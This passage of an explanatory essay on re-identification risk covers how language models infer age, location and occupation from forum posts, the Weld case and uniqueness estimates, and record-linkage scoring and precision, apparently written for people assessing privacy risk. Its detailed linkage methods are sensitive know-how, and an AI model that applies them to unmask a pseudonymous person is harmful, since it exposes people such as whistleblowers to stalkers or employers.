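| Location | 86.2% | 89.7% |
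| Age | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 78.9% |

The two columns come from different data, so the differences between them do not measure progress. The task behind the real-post figures was also easier than it seems. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to discuss personal matters, and they scored a model only on attributes that a human reader had been fairly sure of. There were 4,160 attributes to infer, eight for each of 520 people, and the readers produced usable labels for 1,066, or about a quarter. The model's accuracy on the rest is unknown. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with real Reddit users, because they judged AutoProfiler's inferences by hand with no independent record of who the users were.

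*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check against what real users said about themselves. It used 208 Reddit users who had stated their age or sex in a label beside their username, and removed comments that directly revealed either. With GPT-4o used for every method, Staab and colleagues' approach, which gives the model a person's whole history at once, was right 92.1% of the time. AutoProfiler scored 57.0%, largely because it failed to finish for 64 of the 208 users, most of whom had long histories. Among users whom every method could handle, AutoProfiler scored 82.2% and Staab and colleagues' simpler approach scored 94.8%. To infer these attributes, an outsider may therefore need only a model that can read enough text at once.

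Khan and colleagues' own system, GraphProfiler, scored 84.6%, but it also records which posts led to each inference, typically about 3% of a person's posts. When the researchers deleted those posts for 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, it still got 73.3% of the attributes right, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. Long histories repeat the same clues, so if Nora deleted her remark about the banks failing in 2008, other remarks could still indicate that she is about forty.

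To link an account, an outsider usually needs to infer several attributes correctly. If errors are independent, all three of age, location and occupation would be correct for about 48% of people, based on Staab and colleagues' accuracy figures (0.783 × 0.862 × 0.716). An outsider who required all three to match would miss the rest.

### Inferences checked by the people they describe

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 Americans to install an app and let it read their contacts, location, calendar and ten photos. Language models then produced five inferences about each person, choosing ones that seemed sensitive, specific and likely to be true. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate.

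This is much worse than the scores for forum posts, although the models were smaller and weren't given a list of attributes already found by a human. The data were also private, unlike forum posts, so the study shows what an app company or a broker could infer rather than what a stranger could. The inferences are still more accurate than what brokers sell, if the earlier measurement that Radway and colleagues cite is typical. It found that major data brokers were right 24.4% of the time on gender and age bracket.

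Wrong inferences about income were the most common error and made up a third of the inaccuracies, often because the models inferred that people who lived in rich areas were rich. The participants were poorer than Americans in general, with 28.7% earning under $25,000, so the study probably overstates how often this happens. The models also inferred politics and sexuality from neighborhoods. In one case, they inferred that the user was probably a Democrat because of the area's voting history, and might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community because of the area's reputation for diversity.

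Other inferences were true, but of a different person or time. One participant appeared to own or ride a horse, but the rider in the photos was the participant's daughter. Timing errors made up 18.7% of the inaccuracies, and facts about somebody else made up 11.9%. These errors can be worse for linking than obvious mistakes, because a daughter's hobby or a former employer can lead to a real person in the same family or workplace.

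### Why average accuracy misleads

A method can score well by always guessing the most common answer. In one of Zheleva and Getoor's datasets, 92.2% of labeled users were spammers, so calling everyone a spammer was 92.2% accurate but didn't distinguish spammers from other users. Alizadeh and colleagues' survey data raise a similar problem. They gave two OpenAI models the usernames of 1,384 people who had reported their own age, gender, class and politics, and nearly all the accuracy scores exceeded 50%. But one of the four age categories ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original sample was 33, so answering "25 to 64" for everyone would probably have been right more than half the time. The political category "moderate" was also broad, since it included people who were somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative.

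Rare values are harder to guess than common ones but much more useful for finding someone. Suppose that 900 of a forum's 1,000 members work in offices and five, including Nora, are water engineers. A method that labels everyone an office worker is 90% accurate but no help in finding her. One that correctly identifies the five engineers narrows the search to five people, even if it can't classify anyone else. Accuracy on broad categories is therefore a poor guide to how well a method can single someone out. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested models on people's occupations, using 50 tweets from each person, and found that accuracy depended significantly on how fine the categories were, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek doing well on broad groups of jobs and worse on narrower ones. An assessor should ask for precision and recall on the specific values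 that would single out people in the group at risk.

Errors are also more common for some groups than others. In Alizadeh and colleagues' survey, GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognizing conservatives than liberals or moderates, and the other model was better at identifying men than women. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models guess demographics from the questions people ask, found that the pattern of guesses stayed stable across repeated runs. It attributes the guesses to the models' built-in expectations rather than chance, so asking again is unlikely to correct them.

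People who don't fit a stereotype are the most likely to be misjudged. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and the oldest had joked about hockey tickets. When asked to match the answers to the writers, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but Grok 4.5 did no better than chance and DeepSeek V4 was right only 23% of the time. When the models weren't given the three ages to choose from, each came within about three years of the teenager's age in at most a third of attempts. With only three texts, chosen because they defy expectations, the study can't measure how common such errors are, but it shows that a model can do well on average and still do very poorly on a particular writer.

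A wrong inference about a person makes them harder to find, but it may harm someone else. If a model classifies saltmarsh_kite as a man because she writes about pumps, a search of the utility's staff will exclude Nora and may wrongly identify one of her male colleagues. Her manager would then suspect him of writing about the contamination report.

Confidence scores are not a reliable way to detect such mistakes. Gong and Liu could use their method's confidence to identify the users whose attributes it inferred correctly, and Du and colleagues found that AutoProfiler's most confident inferences were the most accurate. But in Lee's test, the three least accurate models had average confidence of 73% to 88%, and for five of the six models higher confidence did not go with more correct answers. Before using a confidence score to decide which matches to trust, an assessor needs to test it on people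 whose attributes are known, including some who are unusual for their age, job or neighborhood.

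## How few attributes single a person out

An inference helps an outsider find someone only if it rules other people out. How many people it rules out depends on how common the attribute is, how it combines with other attributes and how often the inference is wrong.

### Groups and bits

Port Ansel, an invented city, has 50,000 registered voters, including Nora's friend Dana. If they are split evenly between two sexes, 12 five-year age bands and 20 districts, and these attributes are independent, then about 104 voters share each of the 2 × 12 × 20 = 480 combinations.

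Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, calls a person *k*-anonymous if they belong to a group of *k* people with the same attributes. Dana is therefore 104-anonymous. A person is unique if *k* is 1. Data publishers also use *k*-anonymity as a safeguard, by making sure no group is smaller than some chosen *k*.

An exact birth date would almost always make Dana unique. Her age band covers 1,826 days, so the chance that none of the other 103 voters in her group was born on the same day is:

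(1 − 1/1,826)¹⁰³ ≈ 95%

Researchers often measure identifying information in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of *N* people takes log₂ *N* bits, or 15.6 for Port Ansel's voters. Learning that a person has an attribute value shared by a fraction *p* of people gives −log₂ *p* bits.

| What the outsider learns about Dana | Bits gained | Voters who still fit |
|---|---|---|
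| Nothing yet | 0 | 50,000 |
| Sex | 1.0 | 25,000 |
| Age band | 3.6 | 2,083 |
| District | 4.3 | 104 |
| Exact birth date | 10.8 | Usually 1 |

Rare values give more bits than common ones. If five of the 50,000 voters are water engineers, learning that someone is one of them gives 13.3 bits, more than sex, age band and district together. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) mentions an Illinois ZIP code where the census counted only two Black women.

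The bits simply add up only when the attributes are independent. If a district consists mostly of student housing, learning that a resident is 20 adds little information. Reaching 15.6 bits also doesn't guarantee that a person is unique. If 50,000 voters fell at random into 50,000 equally likely combinations of attributes, some combinations would have several voters and others none, and only about 37% of voters would be unique.

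### What inference errors cost

The table assumes that the outsider knows each attribute for certain. Suppose instead that they infer Dana's sex with accuracy *a*. If both sexes are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, the inference gives:

I = 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

Inferring that the account holder is a woman gives 1 bit of information at 100% accuracy, 0.53 at 90%, 0.28 at 80% and none at 50%, which is a coin toss. The information falls quickly because the outsider can no longer rule out the men. At 90% accuracy, each man is still one-ninth as likely as each woman to be the account holder. Two independent inferences at 90% accuracy give about as much information as one known fact, and at 80% it takes nearly four.

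If the outsider infers Dana's sex, age band and district with 80% accuracy each, and wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other values, the three together give 5.2 bits of information instead of 8.9. The outsider is then as uncertain as if choosing among 1,360 equally likely voters instead of 104. In practice, a wrong age guess is usually in a neighboring band, so the loss of information would be somewhat smaller.

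More accurate inference helps little when the attributes carry too little information to single a person out. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* predicted people's visible traits from photographs and used them to look for the same people's genomes. This seldom found the right genome, and using the people's actual traits worked only slightly better, because too many people share the same few traits.

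### The Weld case

In May 1996 William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, collapsed on stage at a college graduation. Newspapers named the hospital and reported his tests and diagnosis of influenza. The state's Group Insurance Commission had been giving researchers hospital data on state employees. The data omitted names but included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code.

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Weld's city, Cambridge, for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes law professor Paul Ohm's account of what followed. Six people in Cambridge had Weld's birth date, and three of them were men. Of those men, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney found his hospital record and sent it to his office.

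The case influenced the federal health privacy rule that took effect in 2003. Under the rule's "Safe Harbor" method, a data holder must reduce birth dates to years and ZIP codes to their first three digits. Barth-Jones calculates that 7,299 other people would have matched Weld's description after these reductions.

### How many Americans are unique

Sweeney then estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date. For each ZIP code, she compared the number of people in each age group in the 1990 census with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer people in that group, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. Otherwise, she counted none of them.

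This rule overcounts unique people in most ZIP codes. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40% will be unique.

Golle used the 2000 census, which counts people in each ZIP code by single year of age, and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If *n* people share someone's sex, age and ZIP code, counting that person, the chance that none of the others has the same birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. Golle estimated that sex, full birth date and ZIP code together singled out 63% of the US population in 2000 and 61% in 1990.

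Golle couldn't explain the gap between his figure and Sweeney's 87% without more detail on her method, but suspected that the coarse age groups in the 1990 ZIP code data caused it. Sweeney's counting rule may explain much of the gap. A commenter on John D. Cook's mathematics blog made a rough estimate using an article's figures of 25,000 people in an average ZIP code and 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex. The estimate was that about 64% of people would be unique, close to Golle's figure, whereas a rule like Sweeney's would count everyone in that ZIP code as unique.

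Golle's results show how much depends on the full birth date:

| Known besides sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Birth month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

An outsider who estimates ages from forum posts gets a birth year at best. Golle found that sex, ZIP code and birth year leave a typical person under 50 in a group of about 200. An outsider who gets the full birth date from another source can narrow the search much further, even for people who aren't unique. Sex, county and full birth date leave 43.6% of Americans in groups of five or fewer.

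How easily people can be singled out also varies widely by age. Among people over 60, the share in groups of five or fewer rises to 63%. Young people in college towns are much harder to single out. Barth-Jones estimates that only about 6% of the 20-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code had a birth date that no other man there shared.

Anyone assessing the risk of being identified should look at each person's risk as well as the average. *Identifying Individual Vulnerability Based on Public Data* (Ferro, Singh and Sherr, 2013) ranks each person in a dataset by how closely public profiles match them and how many similar profiles there are. Someone with a common name may be harder to single out because many profiles are similar.

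### What an incomplete register can prove

Barth-Jones's main objection to the Weld case is that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population. Sweeney could see that no other man on the list shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared both. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. If there were as many at the time of the match, the chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday was 62%. Barth-Jones concludes that the match had at best a two-thirds chance of being right, and that Weld's identification really depended on the news reports.

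The objection is sound, but the figure seems too low. It treats the birthdays of all 173 other men as unknown, although Sweeney could check those of the registered men on the voter list. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35% of Cambridge's adults were unregistered, which would be about 61 of these men. The chance that none of them had Weld's birthday is (364/365)⁶¹, or about 85%.

A second man with the same birthday wouldn't necessarily make the match wrong, either. If two men fit a record equally well, an outsider who picks one still has a 50% chance of being right. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, separate the two probabilities. For a population of *n* people, in which each person has a given combination of attributes with probability *p*:

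- The chance that a person with that combination is unique is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.
- The chance that a match to that person is correct is (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / (*np*).

Without using the voter list, they estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the hospital data had also shown that he had five children, the estimated chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

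Rocher and colleagues answered a common defense of releasing partial data. An insurer might publish the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers and argue that even if only one record fits a man, it could be someone else's, because he may be among the customers left out. Their model learns from the sample how common each value is and which values tend to go together, then estimates *p* for the whole population. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from census, survey and other data. When the model was trained on 1% of a US census population and gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time.

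"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" found that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract applies this figure to all Americans, and later papers repeat that claim. The figure assumes that an outsider knows all 15 attributes and that both sources record them identically. An outsider who inferred each attribute from posts with 90% accuracy and independent errors would get all 15 right for about one person in five.

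An incomplete register is a bigger problem for someone who starts with an account and looks for its owner than for someone who starts with a named person. If Nora's manager finds only one woman on the Calder Mills register who fits saltmarsh_kite, the account could still belong to someone who never registered. Sweeney, however, started with Weld. In *No silver bullet* (2014), Narayanan and Felten point out that she needed only his birth date, sex and ZIP code, which she could have found elsewhere if he had not been registered. She could then check the medical details against the news.

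### Larger populations

Researchers usually test linkage on small groups, where it is easiest. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) forecasts how success falls as the candidate pool grows. Its measure of success is correctness, the share of people an outsider would identify by picking at random among everyone who fits each person's description. Suppose four of a forum's ten members have unique descriptions and the other six form three pairs with matching descriptions. The outsider identifies the four and, on average, three of the six, so correctness is 70% although only 40% of members are unique.

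The forecast uses two numbers, the entropy, which is the average number of bits that the attributes provide, and the heaviness of the tail, which is how much of the population has rare combinations of attributes. If a method identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the forecast is that it will identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

A popular rule holds that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The rule assumes that all combinations of attributes are equally common. In the researchers' model, even 40 bits could identify between 45% and 99% of the world's population, with the lower figure for a heavy-tailed distribution.

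For a population ten times larger than the one measured, the forecasts were typically off by about 5 percentage points when attributes matched exactly, and by 10 for machine learning methods such as face recognition. For a population a thousand times larger, the errors grew to 29 and 23 points, respectively. The paper forecasts that one face recognition system could identify 62% of humanity from a single photograph, but this is very uncertain because it extrapolates from a test on a million faces.

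The forecast for writing style is more reassuring. In it, a method tested on 500 authors lost accuracy quickly once the pool exceeded 100 to 1,000 people. The method could identify a commenter from among a forum's known writers, but in a whole country it might find only a few people with unusual styles or topics. It predates the language model agents that Lermen and colleagues tested, which also use the facts in a person's posts. Even low accuracy can expose many people, since 5% accuracy in a pool of a million means 50,000 correct identifications.

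Professional profiles contain enough detail to single people out from a very large pool. For *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024) collected the locations and listed skills of 3,352 LinkedIn users. They combined these with the audience sizes LinkedIn shows advertisers and estimated how many skills make someone unique among about 970 million users.

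| Chance of being unique | Location plus randomly chosen skills | Location plus the person's rarest skills |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13 skills | 5 skills |
| 90% | 21 skills | 14 skills |

LinkedIn doesn't report audiences smaller than 300, so these figures were estimated with a model. The researchers couldn't confirm that their sample was representative. They tested the result by aiming ads at three of themselves, and every ad that used at least 13 skills reached only the intended person. LinkedIn had blocked such narrow targeting by November 2023, but this didn't make the profiles any less distinctive.

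Nora's profile already includes her name, so its uniqueness matters mainly to someone who can infer the same skills from her forum posts. If each inference were 90% accurate and errors were independent, they would get all five rare skills right 59% of the time and all thirteen random ones 25% of the time.

### From a unique record to a name

To put a name to a unique record, the outsider needs a second source that names the same person and records the same attributes in the same way. Barth-Jones estimated that 45,000 of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents were adults with a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. About 16,000 of them weren't on the voter list. Of the remaining 29,000, only those who were also in the hospital data had a record that could be matched to a name.

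Sweeney's team later tried to re-identify volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA and health information. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of 1,130 volunteers had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. Sweeney's site, AboutMyInfo, puts the share of correct names at 84% to 97%. The team also used public information other than voter lists, so it might have named fewer people with the lists alone.

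This test had ground truth, which a data publisher usually lacks. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes a way to estimate re-identification risk without it. The method builds an artificial population from the data, draws an artificial sample from that population and counts how often a match between the two would be correct.

### The dispute over de-identification

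Ohm used the Weld case in a widely read article, *Broken Promises of Privacy*, to argue that removing names doesn't make data anonymous. Another law professor, Jane Yakowitz, replied that abandoning de-identified data would cost society valuable research. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Yakowitz and Barth-Jones also argued that health data carry little risk, in a paper on a Supreme Court case about prescription records.

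The argument resumed in 2014, when Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, published a report defending de-identification. Narayanan and Felten responded with *No silver bullet*. In ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), Castro compared them to Lord Kelvin, the physicist who declared heavier-than-air flight impossible.

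Defenders of de-identification rely mainly on the record of known attacks. In *De-Identification*, a reply to Narayanan and Felten, El Emam and Arbuckle cite their own review of 14 attacks. Only two involved data de-identified to existing standards, and both had very low success rates. Barth-Jones describes a federal test in which experts tried to match about 15,000 hospital records, de-identified under the Safe Harbor method, to a commercial database and got two right.

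Cavoukian and Castro point out that researchers named only two of 480,189 Netflix users in a released set of film ratings. But those researchers had also shown that someone who knew a little about a user's tastes would have a better than 80% chance of finding that user's record. Narayanan and Felten object that many published attacks are demonstrations, not attempts to name as many people as possible. They compare the Netflix demonstration to a video of someone defeating a car's security system, which should worry every owner of that model. El Emam and Arbuckle answer that a security flaw works the same way on every copy, while the chance of re-identification varies from record to record. They are right that one success doesn't expose everyone, but naming only two people doesn't show that the others are safe.

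Researchers also disagree about what an outsider might know. El Emam's team prepared insurance claims data for a public contest, the Heritage Health Prize, and estimated each patient's risk of being re-identified at about 1%. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how they simulated 10,000 attempts by someone who knew some facts about a patient but not whether the patient was in the data. The organizers hired Narayanan to attack the data, and he put the risk at up to 12.5%. He assumed that the outsider knew the year of each visit and seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. About a quarter of patients had that many codes, and about half of those patients were unique.

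El Emam and Arbuckle call this unrealistic. They add that someone who already knew seven diagnoses would learn little more, and that Narayanan didn't name a single patient. His 12.5% does measure uniqueness, not successful re-identification. Narayanan and Felten conclude from the gap that calculating any such probability is meaningless, because it depends on arbitrary assumptions about what the outsider knows. That goes too far. Although a single figure such as 1% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, an assessor can calculate the risk under several stated assumptions and see which ones matter.

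In a column summarized by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Barth-Jones thinks the dispute depends on whether de-identification must give an absolute guarantee to count as working. He compares it to door locks and seatbelts, which people value even though they sometimes fail. The tests support him for health records that have few fields and whose dates and places have been made less precise.

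Those tests don't cover data with many details about each person. Narayanan and Felten cite a study of mobile phone records in which four random points of time and place singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half. Cavoukian and Castro themselves accepted that data this detailed may need legal restrictions on who can use it. Nora's nine years of forum posts are closer to the phone records than to the hospital records, because they contain many details that nobody has made less precise.

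## How to score a match and count the errors

Two records of the same person rarely agree on everything, because people change their names, clerks make typing errors, and an age inferred from posts may be ten years off. Records of different people can also agree on many details. Anyone who links records therefore needs a rule for how much agreement counts as a match, and a way to measure how often the rule is wrong.

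### Adding up the evidence

The classic rule comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau. For each field, such as name or age, it needs two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

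A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Logarithms to base 2 give the weights in bits.

Suppose Nora's friend Dana has a photo-sharing account under her own name. An outsider infers her age band from her posts, then compares the account with one entry on Port Ansel's register of 50,000 voters.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
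|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 1 in 5,000 | +12.2 | −4.3 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −4.6 |
| Inferred age band | 0.70 | 1 in 12 | +3.1 | −1.6 |

A disagreement on age costs only 1.6 bits, because the outsider's guess is wrong 30% of the time anyway. If all three fields agree, the score is 16.3 bits. To turn that into a probability, the outsider adds the prior odds, meaning the odds of a match before comparing any fields:

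log₂(odds of a match) = log₂(prior odds) + sum of the weights

If Dana is certainly on this register, the odds that any given entry is hers are 1 to 49,999. Multiplying the ratios gives the same answer as adding their logarithms:

(1/49,999) × 4,750 × 1.96 × 8.4 ≈ 1.56

For a match on name, sex and age, odds of 1.56 to 1 are a probability of about 61%, which we can check by counting. About ten other voters in Port Ansel share Dana's name, five of those also share her sex, and on average 0.42 of those five share her age band. Dana's own entry agrees on all three fields 65% of the time, so the probability that a matching entry is hers is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.42), or about 61%.

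If there is only a 40% chance that Dana is on the register, the prior probability for each entry falls to 1 in 125,000 and the posterior probability of a match falls to about 38%.

Both figures are based on the entry alone. An outsider who reads the whole register and finds no other entry that agrees on all three fields can be more confident in the match. Their confidence rises to 82% if Dana is certainly registered, and to 46% if the chance that Dana is registered is 40%.

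Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. They linked the pairs above the upper one, rejected the pairs below the lower one and sent those in between to a clerk as "possible links". They proved that this rule leaves the clerk the fewest pairs for any chosen limits on the share of false pairs linked and the share of true pairs rejected. Their rule does not use prior odds, but LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* explains a related version, based on Bayes' theorem, that does. An assessor needs that version because the same 16.3 bits can mean a 61% or a 38% probability of a match, depending on the prior odds.

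Simpler scores lose a lot of information. Ferro and colleagues rate a profile by the share of common fields that agree. Their formula allows weights, but they count every field equally in their worked example. An entry that matches Dana on everything but sex then scores two out of three, and so does one that matches her on everything but name. With the weights in the table, the first has about a 3% chance of being hers, and the second has a chance of about 1 in 61,000.

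### What can distort the score

The outsider can estimate *u* by counting how common each value is in the register. Estimating *m* is harder. If 2% of accounts and 1% of register entries have the name wrong, and 2% of people changed their names between the two records, then *m* for the name is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.95. For an inferred attribute, *m* is roughly the accuracy of the inference, so using an accuracy figure measured on a different group of people will distort every score.

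Fellegi and Sunter also showed how to estimate these probabilities without knowing which pairs are true matches. With three independent fields, a researcher counts how often each pattern of agreement occurs across the two files, then solves seven equations for three values of *m*, three of *u* and the number of true matches. Fellegi and Sunter warned that the estimates can be far off when the files are small or the fields are not independent.

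**Name frequency.** Using a single *u* for all names ignores large differences in how common they are. The 61% would fall to 14% if Dana's name were ten times as common and rise to 94% if the name were ten times as rare.

In Fellegi and Sunter's model, a field that is missing from either record has a weight of zero. If Dana's posts gave no clue to her age, her probability would drop from 61% to 16%. If the outsider wrongly counted the missing age as a disagreement, her probability would drop to 6%. Ferro and colleagues' score leaves missing fields out of the calculation, so a profile that showed only the right sex would get a perfect score.

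**Correlated fields.** Like the bits in the previous section, the weights can be added only if the fields are independent, both among true pairs and among false pairs. Name and sex clearly aren't. If all ten of the other voters with Dana's name are women, learning that the account holder is a woman rules out none of them, and the true probability is 44% instead of 61%. Inferred attributes make this problem worse, because an outsider who guesses income, politics and race from a person's neighborhood would count the same clue three times.

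Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method would still work well despite such dependence if the records contained enough identifying information. That is a reasonable hope for hospital files with full names and birth dates, but less so for a forum account. Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, found that a classifier that treated fields as independent relied mainly on names and produced many false matches between people with the same name.

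Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion pairs, so people who link large files usually compare only records that already agree on something, such as the sound of the surname. This step, called **blocking**, saves work and prevents some false links, but it also rejects, unexamined, every true pair whose records fall into different blocks. If the outsider compared Dana's account only with voters in her inferred age band, recall could not exceed 70%, however good the rest of the method was. Language model systems have the same limit when they draw up a shortlist. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the shortlist of 15 candidates included the right account for only about 80% of users.

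### Precision at a realistic base rate

A method with a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong matches. Goga and colleagues give the example of a method that accepts 90% of true pairs and only 1% of false ones. Given 1,000 true pairs and 999,000 false pairs, it returns 900 correct matches and 9,990 wrong ones, so its precision is 8%. In Port Ansel, an error rate of 1% per pair would match each account to about 500 wrong voters.

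Many methods avoid some of this by returning at most one candidate for each person. An assessor can then count errors per person searched for, using three rates that Lermen and colleagues define:

- The true positive rate (TPR), which is the same as recall, is the share of people in the candidate pool for whom the method returns the right account.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of people in the pool for whom it returns a wrong account.
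- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people who are not in the pool for whom it returns any account at all.

If π is the base rate, then:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

The table applies this to 10,000 people, using a method with a TPR of 0.5 and both error rates at 0.02.

| Base rate (π) | Right account | Wrong account, person in pool | Wrong account, person not in pool | Precision |
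|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 180 | 71% |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 198 | 20% |

The method and its 50% recall are the same in every row. A study that searches only for people who have an account would report the 96%, while a stalker who tries the same method on a forum that one person in a hundred uses would get the 20%.

None of the three rates depends on π, so an assessor can measure them once, on some people with a match and some without, and then calculate precision for any base rate. The FPIR is the hardest to measure. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, with the other two rates unchanged, the method in the table would need an FPIR of about 1 in 2,800. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To show that the method met this target, the assessor would have to search for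 more than 8,000 people who have no account and get no false matches.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still find at least 9% of Reddit users at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But they tested it on only about 5,000 people without a match, and one false match among them would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%, so the claim holds only if there were none. Even then, by the rule of thumb, the true rate could be 3 in 5,000, which would put precision below 2%. The method may be as precise as they calculate, but a test of this size can't show it.

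The choice of candidates matters as much as the base rate. A small random sample of accounts rarely includes two people with the same name, so even a crude method looks precise. When Goga and colleagues added profiles with names like the target's, recall at 95% precision fell from about 90% to 19%.

### Ground truth without exposing anyone

Measuring these rates requires ground truth, but naming real pseudonymous users to get it would cause the harm the assessment is supposed to prevent. Researchers have three main ways to avoid this, and each introduces bias.

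Researchers can use people who publicly link their own accounts. Lermen and colleagues collected users of the technology forum Hacker News who had posted a link to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and tested whether their method could match the accounts again. The users' own links provide good ground truth, and the test reveals no connection they hadn't already made public. But people who advertise the connection have no reason to hide their identity in what they post, so they are easier to match than people like Nora.

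Goga and colleagues provide a rough measure of this bias. At 95% precision, their best general-purpose classifier found 50% of accounts in a sample of people who had linked their own profiles, but only 19% in a sample the researchers had matched through email addresses.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be no higher for ordinary accounts, so any guess the method makes is likely to be right in any setting. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if recall falls and the error rates don't, guesses become less reliable as well as rarer. If recall fell from 50% to 5% among careful people and both error rates stayed at 2%, precision would fall from 96% to 71%, even if everyone had an account in the pool.

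Another option is to split one account in two and test whether a method can rejoin the halves. Researchers can do this with thousands of accounts, including those of people who would never publicly link theirs, and they know that the halves belong together. But the halves are more alike than two separate accounts usually are. If Nora reviewed films under a second pseudonym, she might never mention pumps or kites there, whereas both halves of saltmarsh_kite mention them often.

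Lermen and colleagues made their version of the test harder by discarding a year of posts between the two halves of each account. But they included only people with at least 200 comments over at least three years, so the results are for heavy posters. Splitting accounts also can't test links to a voter register, because neither half comes with a name.

The third option is to ask for volunteers. Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *End User Licence to Open Government Data*, tested two British surveys whose files omit names. From each survey, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) drew 50 people at random among those who had agreed to further research. It gave researchers at the University of Manchester names and addresses for one survey and only addresses for the other. The researchers spent about half a day per person collecting information, tried to pick out each person's record,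 and sent their answers to the ONS for checking.

In the survey with names, the researchers correctly matched six of the 50 people using open sources and 14 after adding data from a marketing company. But for two people they had correctly matched from open sources, the purchased data contradicted what they had found, and they gave up on those matches.

Consent is the fairest basis for such a test, but it skews the sample toward people who don't mind attention. If an assessor asked the staff of Nora's utility to volunteer their forum names, the people with nothing to hide would answer, but Nora has good reason not to tell her employer about saltmarsh_kite. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, and the Manchester team collected details about other household members too.

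All of these designs start with people who have a match, so they don't measure the FPIR. One solution is to delete the right account from the pool and run the search again, so that any profile returned should be wrong. When Goga and colleagues did this, their most careful method still returned a profile for 1% of users. They inspected those profiles and found that half were either duplicates made by the same people or impersonations of them, so even good ground truth can be incomplete.

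### The motivated intruder test

Organizations that want to publish data often can't run a large statistical trial. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells them to apply a "motivated intruder" test. They imagine or hire someone who wants to identify a person in supposedly anonymous data, and ask whether the intruder would be likely to succeed.

According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. The guidance lists the electoral roll, social media and AI chatbots among the likely sources. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher trying to prove a point. For valuable data, such as financial files, the organization should assume that the intruder has better tools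 and may be willing to break the law. The ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law took effect in June 2025, so an assessor should check for a later version.

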